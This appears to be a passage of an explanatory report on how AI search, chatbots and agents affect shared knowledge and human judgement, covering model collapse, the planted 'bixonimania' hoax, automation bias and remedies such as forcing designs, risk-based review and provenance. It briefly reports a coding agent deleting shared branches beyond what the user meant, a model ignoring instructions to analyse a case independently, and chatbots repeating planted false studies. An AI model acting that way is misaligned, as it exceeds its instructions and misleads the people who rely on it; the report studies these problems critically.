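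The researchers counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items or, for questions that didn't ask for a list, when another model judged the answers to be paraphrases of each other. By the end, this had happened in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations. The largest test used the search version and 742 questions about topics such as products and places, and the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74%. The answers didn't collapse when the researchers added no articles.

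One cause was that models favoured their own work. In the version that replaced pages one by one, a model cited 39% of the articles based on its own answers, compared with 7% of human-written pages and 9% of other AI-written pages. The gap remained when the researchers compared only pages with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness.

The surviving answers weren't necessarily the best ones. When Druck and Smith asked nine times for the best Twitch streamers, different names survived each time. In another simulation, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten first-round answers about the best video games but had disappeared by round ten.

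These simulations added no new pages by people, and every added article answered the question the model would face next. The real web is much more varied, and companies may already remove near-duplicates from results. Druck and Smith say they haven't shown that collapse is happening in deployed systems. They also measured whether answers became more alike, but not whether accuracy fell.

But much of the material for such a loop already exists. In a June 2026 audit, about 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited were flagged by a detector as wholly or partly AI-written. Other audits found only 16% to 18%, probably because most of the questions in the June audit asked for comparisons of products, businesses or places. The share was 27.5% for more general questions. Nobody knows how many of these pages came from ChatGPT's own answers, the factor that mattered most in the simulations.

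### An invented disease

A false claim has already spread from planted pages to chatbots and into a journal. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues invented "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly makes people's eyes sore and itchy after too much screen time. They published fake studies of it with obvious clues that they were fake, according to Smithsonian Magazine, including funding from *The Lord of the Rings* and thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots might still have told users in 2025 that they had the condition.

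Three researchers in India then cited the fake studies as genuine in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the paper was retracted after the hoax came to light. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that some researchers use references suggested by AI without reading the papers. If these three did, AI helped bring the fake studies into the peer-reviewed literature, but they could also have found the studies themselves.

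The invented disease was a data void because no real doctor had written about it. Publicity has since filled that void. Some chatbots now treat the disease with suspicion, according to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*, but they may just be finding articles about the hoax.

### Ten pages from one source

Before the Cureus paper was retracted, someone looking up bixonimania could have found the fake studies, a chatbot's answer and that peer-reviewed paper. All three came from the same hoax, but they looked like independent confirmation.

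Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence when the sources aren't independent, as when one operator posts forum comments from several accounts. If nine pages repeat what one historian found in the records, the ten sources together are no stronger evidence than the historian's report alone. Ten historians who each studied the records and reached the same conclusion would be far stronger evidence.

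Pages that share only some of their sources fall in between. Suppose *n* pages estimate how many houses a flood damaged, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two pages' errors is *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With a correlation of 0.5 between pages, ten pages provide about as much information as 1.8 independent estimates, and a thousand provide as much as just under two. Publishing more pages therefore adds very little unless somebody returns to the original evidence.

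In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the final 30 pages for each question contained no more evidence than the original ten. A rewritten paragraph is harder to recognise as repetition than a copied one because it looks like another writer's work. An agent that reports that most of the 30 pages agree may be counting the same few sources several times.

### Answers that become more alike

Similar answers aren't a problem when a question has one correct answer, such as what year a museum opened, and Druck and Smith left out questions of this kind. But people can reasonably disagree about the best films, and a researcher choosing what to study may benefit from an unusual suggestion.

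Removing AI-written pages wouldn't fully protect this variety. Druck and Smith describe a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of great films and then writes the article alone. A detector wouldn't flag the article, even though the chatbot chose the films. They connect this to Andrew Peterson's argument about "knowledge collapse", in which people who can easily get common ideas from AI neglect rarer knowledge that takes more effort to find. The rare knowledge can still exist, as the county history does on its library shelf, but people stop using it. Peterson's term doesn't refer to the fall to zero in the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar.

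*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes a remedy in its title. Using several different models should help if they omit different things, but it would help less if they all searched the same pages. Druck and Smith cite a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different models that shared a database grew more alike over time. The simulation doesn't show how similar today's chatbots are, but it suggests that asking another chatbot may not provide an independent opinion.

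### An AI that learns from the people it informs

Even an AI that makes nothing up can distort what people believe by changing whose information counts. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this with a mathematical model. Each person receives one imperfect piece of evidence about some quantity at the start, and no new evidence ever arrives. People then repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to. An AI also averages people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them:

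AI(next) = ρ·AI + (1 − ρ)·(weighted average of everyone's beliefs)

Belief(next) = (1 − β)·(average of the beliefs a person hears) + β·AI

A high ρ means that the AI updates slowly, and a high β means that a person relies on it heavily. Everyone in the model eventually reaches the same belief. Acemoglu and colleagues judge that shared belief by its distance from the simple average of all the original evidence, which is the best estimate anyone could make.

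Suppose a majority group contains two-thirds of the people, and everyone is ten times as likely to be connected to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other. Without AI, the majority's evidence gets 78% of the weight in the final belief, although its fair share is 67%. The table shows the majority's final weight after adding an AI that gives the majority exactly its fair share of the training weight. The results are calculated from the paper's formula with invented values.

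| Who relies on the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the minority (β = 0.9, against 0.1 for the majority) | 83% | 74% |
| Mostly the majority (β = 0.9, against 0.1 for the minority) | 55% | 63% |

Whichever group relies on the AI more, fast updating leaves the final belief further from the fair 67% than it was without AI, while slow updating leaves it closer. A fast AI keeps learning from beliefs that it and the social network have already distorted, then passes them back to the same people.

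Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general version. They look for training weights that improve learning at every level of reliance on the AI and across a range of levels of separation between the groups. If the AI updates faster than some threshold, essentially no range of weights works in all these cases. A developer who knew exactly how people used a fast-updating AI might still find weights that helped, so the result doesn't mean that such an AI always does harm.

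Giving the minority extra weight isn't a dependable fix either. When people rely only lightly on the AI, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately separated, but it overcorrects if they are well mixed and makes learning worse if they rarely talk to each other.

The advantage of slow updating depends heavily on no new evidence arriving. A slow AI mostly preserves the views people held before they influenced each other, which is ideal if the facts never change. During an epidemic, the same AI would give out-of-date advice. People in the model also never notice when they hear the same evidence again, so they can't discount it.

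Local AI systems do better than a global one in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The model has two topics, and only one group knows about each topic firsthand. Each topic has its own AI, which learns only from the informed group, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. With this setup, learning improves on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing the two local systems with a single global one, which uses the same training weights for both topics, makes learning worse on at least one of them.

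This result follows partly from the set-up, because each local AI already learns from the right people. In practice, someone would have to identify those people, and a town can be wrong about its own history. A system that learned from the local archive would probably be more accurate about the stone bridge than one that learned from the whole web, but one that learned from residents' memories might repeat the story about the flood.

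## What protects human judgement and shared knowledge?

A local archive can correct the story about the stone bridge only if someone consults it. Some remedies are meant to make individuals more likely to check, by slowing them down, showing them where an AI's answer is weak or prompting them to question it. Others are meant to keep errors out of shared resources or make them easier to trace.

If researchers count only how often people follow an AI's wrong advice, a remedy can look successful just because it makes people ignore the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as following the AI when its advice helps and relying on oneself when it doesn't. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a warning makes someone who used to follow every answer reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80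 right ones. If they get fewer than 16 of those 26 questions (about 62%) right on their own, the warning leaves them worse off.

### Deciding before the AI answers

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgements, a technique called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it on 199 people receiving AI advice. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

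| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The designs made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because people also rejected some good advice. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, people using the designs were correct about five percentage points less often. Deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting 30 seconds. People found the forcing designs more complex but were about as willing to use them often.

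Later trials are less encouraging about having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who committed to an answer first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so the doctors had little bad advice to resist.

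In the transcripts, the AI also seemed to borrow from the doctor's answer when it could see it, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A second opinion is less useful if it copies the first, so designers could hide the doctor's answer from the AI until both have finished.

People who decide before seeing an AI's answer may still give up their own too easily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether this made theirs better or worse. An expert who began at 40% and saw the AI's 60% would typically end up near 50%. Averaging the two estimates is reasonable when both judges are equally good, but it also moves the expert halfway towards the AI when the AI is badly wrong. Time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect.

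*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse. A pause to think doesn't give people knowledge they lack.

### Showing doubt and showing sources

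An AI system could show users which parts of its answer are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

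Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The highlights showed how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim was to be true. If nearly every web page about the bridge includes the claim that it collapsed, "collapsed" is a very likely word and would probably stay unmarked, even if the claim is false. People may also have assumed that the unmarked text was correct.

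*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three other designs on 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. A disclaimer, highlighted uncertainty and an answer that didn't state its conclusion all reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the AI.

Evidence conflicts on whether citations help people judge AI answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. But in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), citations made 46 doctors more receptive to the model's answers, whether right or wrong. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the model's answer 34% of the time,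 and a citation that seemed to support the model raised this to 77%. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, such a citation lowered the rate at which doctors resisted the model's answer from 92% to 35%.

The doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported the answers, so some may have been generous because they already accepted the answer. Even so, their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. Without the model's advice, they would have avoided the new mistakes but given fewer correct answers overall.

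The effort of checking may explain some of the conflict. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking a reference to a whole county history takes a lot of work, while checking a photograph of the paragraph about the bridge repairs would take seconds.

### Questions and objections

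An agent often shows its user a plan before it starts work, which gives the user a chance to catch misunderstandings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question about such plans with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks. One kind required people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and the other to consider what would happen if a key step changed.

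The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking both questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. Yet people considered the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that went by user ratings would choose the weaker design. The experiment covered writing, not code, but the question about assumptions might also have suited the coding agent that misread "clean up old branches", since the agent had assumed that the user wanted to delete the shared copies.

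Prompting people to consider the opposite view works in a similar way. When people imagined the results of the opposite search, slanted Google searches had roughly half the effect on their beliefs. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that made people reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. It also notes that users tend to give worse ratings to designs that encourage deliberation.

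In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents argue in front of the user, who would have to settle the dispute. One agent would act as a devil's advocate. The researchers want the agents to differ substantially, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes and then agree. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't test the design. They also acknowledge that a user whose eyes move rapidly between competing arguments may be thinking hard or may just be confused.

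An agent that always objects would object to true claims too, so its objection gives the user no reason to think a claim is false. Only the evidence it presents can help. The number-puzzle experiment suggested that agents that search widely may correct more mistakes than agents that argue for the sake of it.

### Training and feedback

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that a sample from the US Military Academy was less prone to automation bias than the general public, and attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI. But the academy selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before any training.

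People can learn how much to rely on an AI if they find out when it was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each round and adjusted to the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. Outside experiments, people often don't get this feedback. Someone who takes financial advice may wait years to learn whether it was good, and a reader who accepts the bridge story may never find out that it was false.

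Rewarding people for accuracy may not make up for what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice almost stopped people from admitting ignorance, even though the advice was usually wrong and some studies paid people for accuracy. They answered more questions but got fewer right. In an encyclopaedia, leaving a gap does less harm than filling it with a confident guess.

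### Fewer approvals, better chosen

Asking a person to approve more of an agent's actions can make review worse. Each extra prompt about a harmless action takes up attention and gives the person another reason to expect the next action to be harmless. Anthropic's testers, for example, were less likely to refuse dangerous commands that appeared late in a session.

Risk-based review saves attention for the actions that could do the most damage. In an invented example, a reviewer has one hour for 1,000 actions. Ten contain serious errors, and eight of those are among the 60 actions that delete, publish or spend money.

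| | Approve every action | Read only the 60 risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 3.6 seconds | 1 minute |
| Chance of catching an error in an action read | 10% | 80% |
| Serious errors caught | 1 | about 6 |

The second reviewer never sees the other two errors. The bridge sentence would probably be one of them, since adding a line to an article on a small town looks harmless. Random sampling can show whether the unread actions are as safe as they seem. If 5% of an account's edits are wrong, fully checking 50 chosen at random gives a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is about 39%.

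A sample that small won't catch most errors, but it gives the reviewer feedback that everyday use rarely provides. They can check more of the agent's work if the sample turns up many errors and less if it turns up few. They should also start a new sample when the agent takes on a different kind of task.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. *From model failure to system harm* cites research that found a clinician's presence isn't a sufficient safeguard unless the clinician has the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene. It also describes a trial of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly protect against this.

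A system can also withhold some of its advice. *From model failure to system harm* cites one such method that reduced automation bias. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) predicts that abstention will spare users who consider themselves experts some of the effort of judging advice, but won't necessarily help those who feel less sure of themselves.

A law can't guarantee careful review just by requiring a person to be involved. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk category if they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But people may still rely too much on a system that is only meant to support them. If a signature counts as "proper" review, a reviewer could satisfy the rule by approving the system's output without reading it.

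### Labels, credentials and detectors

Labelling an agent's contributions to an encyclopaedia or a software project helps people decide how to review them. Labels are less useful to readers. For example, telling people that advice came from an AI did not significantly change the effects of sycophancy. Labels also depend on honesty, and curl's maintainers found that people soon stopped admitting they had used AI.

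Marchal and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which would use cryptography to show who owns an agent, which model it runs on and what it has permission to do. A site could then refuse actions outside those permissions. The credentials would also make it easier to hold an honest agent's operator responsible. But an agent with no credentials could still claim to be a person, unless the site also asked people to prove who they are. That would burden volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and Marchal and colleagues warn that such records could help with surveillance.

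They also propose signed provenance chains, which would record where a piece of content came from and how it changed. In the bridge case, a complete chain would show that the newspaper's story came from the encyclopaedia and was not independent evidence. It wouldn't reveal the original misreading, because the agent did consult the county history. Current tools such as SynthID, which puts a hidden watermark in AI output, mostly show only whether an AI made something. They miss unmarked content, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

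AI-text detectors can work without the writer's cooperation, but how much to trust a flag depends on how common AI text is among the texts being checked. Suppose an encyclopaedia receives 1,000 drafts, and its detector catches 90% of the AI-written ones.

| AI-written share of drafts | False-alarm rate | AI-written drafts flagged | Human drafts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
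| 15% | 1% | 135 | 8.5 | 94% |
| 15% | 10% | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

If a ban on AI text cuts the share of AI-written drafts from 15% to 2%, a much larger share of the same detector's flags will fall on honest writers. Editors who have learned to trust the detector may not notice, which is also a form of automation bias.

Pangram's false-alarm rate seems to be far below 1%, so missed AI text is probably a bigger problem than false alarms. If it misses 31% of AI text, as one test suggested it might, more than 45 of the 150 AI-written drafts in the first row would go undetected. A detector also can't check whether a draft is accurate. Wiki Education handles both limits fairly well by asking the writers of flagged drafts for the passages that support each claim.

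### Claims that a reader can refute

That request resembles what Marchal and colleagues call falsifiability. They want an agent to present each claim so that someone could prove it wrong. When asked, the agent would list its evidence and tools, show how much weight it gave to conflicting sources, and say what would show its conclusion is wrong.

In the bridge example, the agent could quote the county history and add that its own claim is wrong if the passage describes only a closure. If the quotation was accurate, the volunteer could then reject the sentence without going to the library. A short quotation makes checking easier, whereas a long account of the agent's reasoning might discourage it, because people can take the existence of an explanation as a reason to trust the answer. Marchal and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached the answer.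 A quotation avoids that problem because the reader can compare it with the source.

"Knowledge sanctuaries" would protect the sources themselves. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain these collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Both people and agents could consult them when other sources had begun to copy each other.

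The experiments on model collapse support part of the idea, since keeping some of the original human text prevented most of the damage. They didn't test whether a protected collection helps people settle disputes. People would also have to keep a sanctuary up to date and decide what belongs in it. Marchal and colleagues note that standards of evidence differ between cultures, and want communities to have a say in how AI systems use their knowledge. Obscure topics may benefit least, since a collection of basic knowledge might well leave out facts about a small town's bridge.

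Marchal and colleagues propose credentials, provenance chains, falsifiable claims and sanctuaries but don't test them. Some components are already in use. Watermarks and technical standards for signed content exist, and Wikipedia's visual editor now checks pasted text for hidden traces of chatbots. Wiki Education's requests for supporting passages are a manual version of falsifiable claims.

### Paying for maintenance

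AI companies could pay for the shared resources their systems use, but money wouldn't necessarily bring back contributors. Despite Stack Overflow's agreement with OpenAI, new questions on the site fell by 73% between 2024 and 2025. The decline was already under way, so this isn't a fair test of whether payment works, but it illustrates the difference between supporting a site's owner and giving programmers a reason to post there.

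What people are paid for also matters. Paying per article or bug report encourages people to have an agent produce as many as possible, much as curl's bounties attracted false reports. Paying people to check sources, repair articles and train new reviewers would fund work that is in short supply. Marchal and colleagues similarly call for investment in librarians, editors, academics and journalists.

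Human-only spaces set aside work for people to do, unlike sanctuaries, which preserve what people have already written. Partial examples include Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text, programming contests without AI, and small coding tasks that a project saves for newcomers. These spaces can train the people who will later review agents' work, but they also turn away useful contributions, and an agent that passes as a person can still get in. A project could turn away fewer useful contributions by reserving only the tasks that people learn from and letting agents do repetitive work.

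### Agents that check facts

Marchal and colleagues also argue that agents could help protect human judgement and shared knowledge. Everyone depends on experts, and patients or clients often can't judge the advice they receive. An agent could explain the jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. It could warn people about faulty arguments in political debate and help them manage their attention. On a larger scale, agents could collect evidence, trace images to their origins and keep reference works up to date. They could also help communities record oral traditions that archives have neglected.

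This case is strongest where people currently check nothing. A patient who would otherwise say nothing may benefit from asking one good question, and a poor question takes only a minute of the doctor's time. The dialogues that weakened conspiracy beliefs show that an AI can correct people when it is designed to. However, an agent that checks a financial adviser for conflicts of interest may have its own if its developer earns money from the products the agent recommends.

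Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, displays a user's correction to a post only after people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it as helpful. If AI systems wrote the corrections, they could appear sooner, but human raters would have more of them to judge. The raters' agreement would also be weaker evidence that a correction is helpful if they all relied on the same chatbot to judge it.

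Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two agents disagree, a third could examine the records of how each reached its answer. This could expose an invented source or a broken chain of evidence. But if all three agents can search only the web, the third will find the same encyclopaedia and newspaper supporting one answer to the bridge question, and nothing supporting the other until someone scans the county history.
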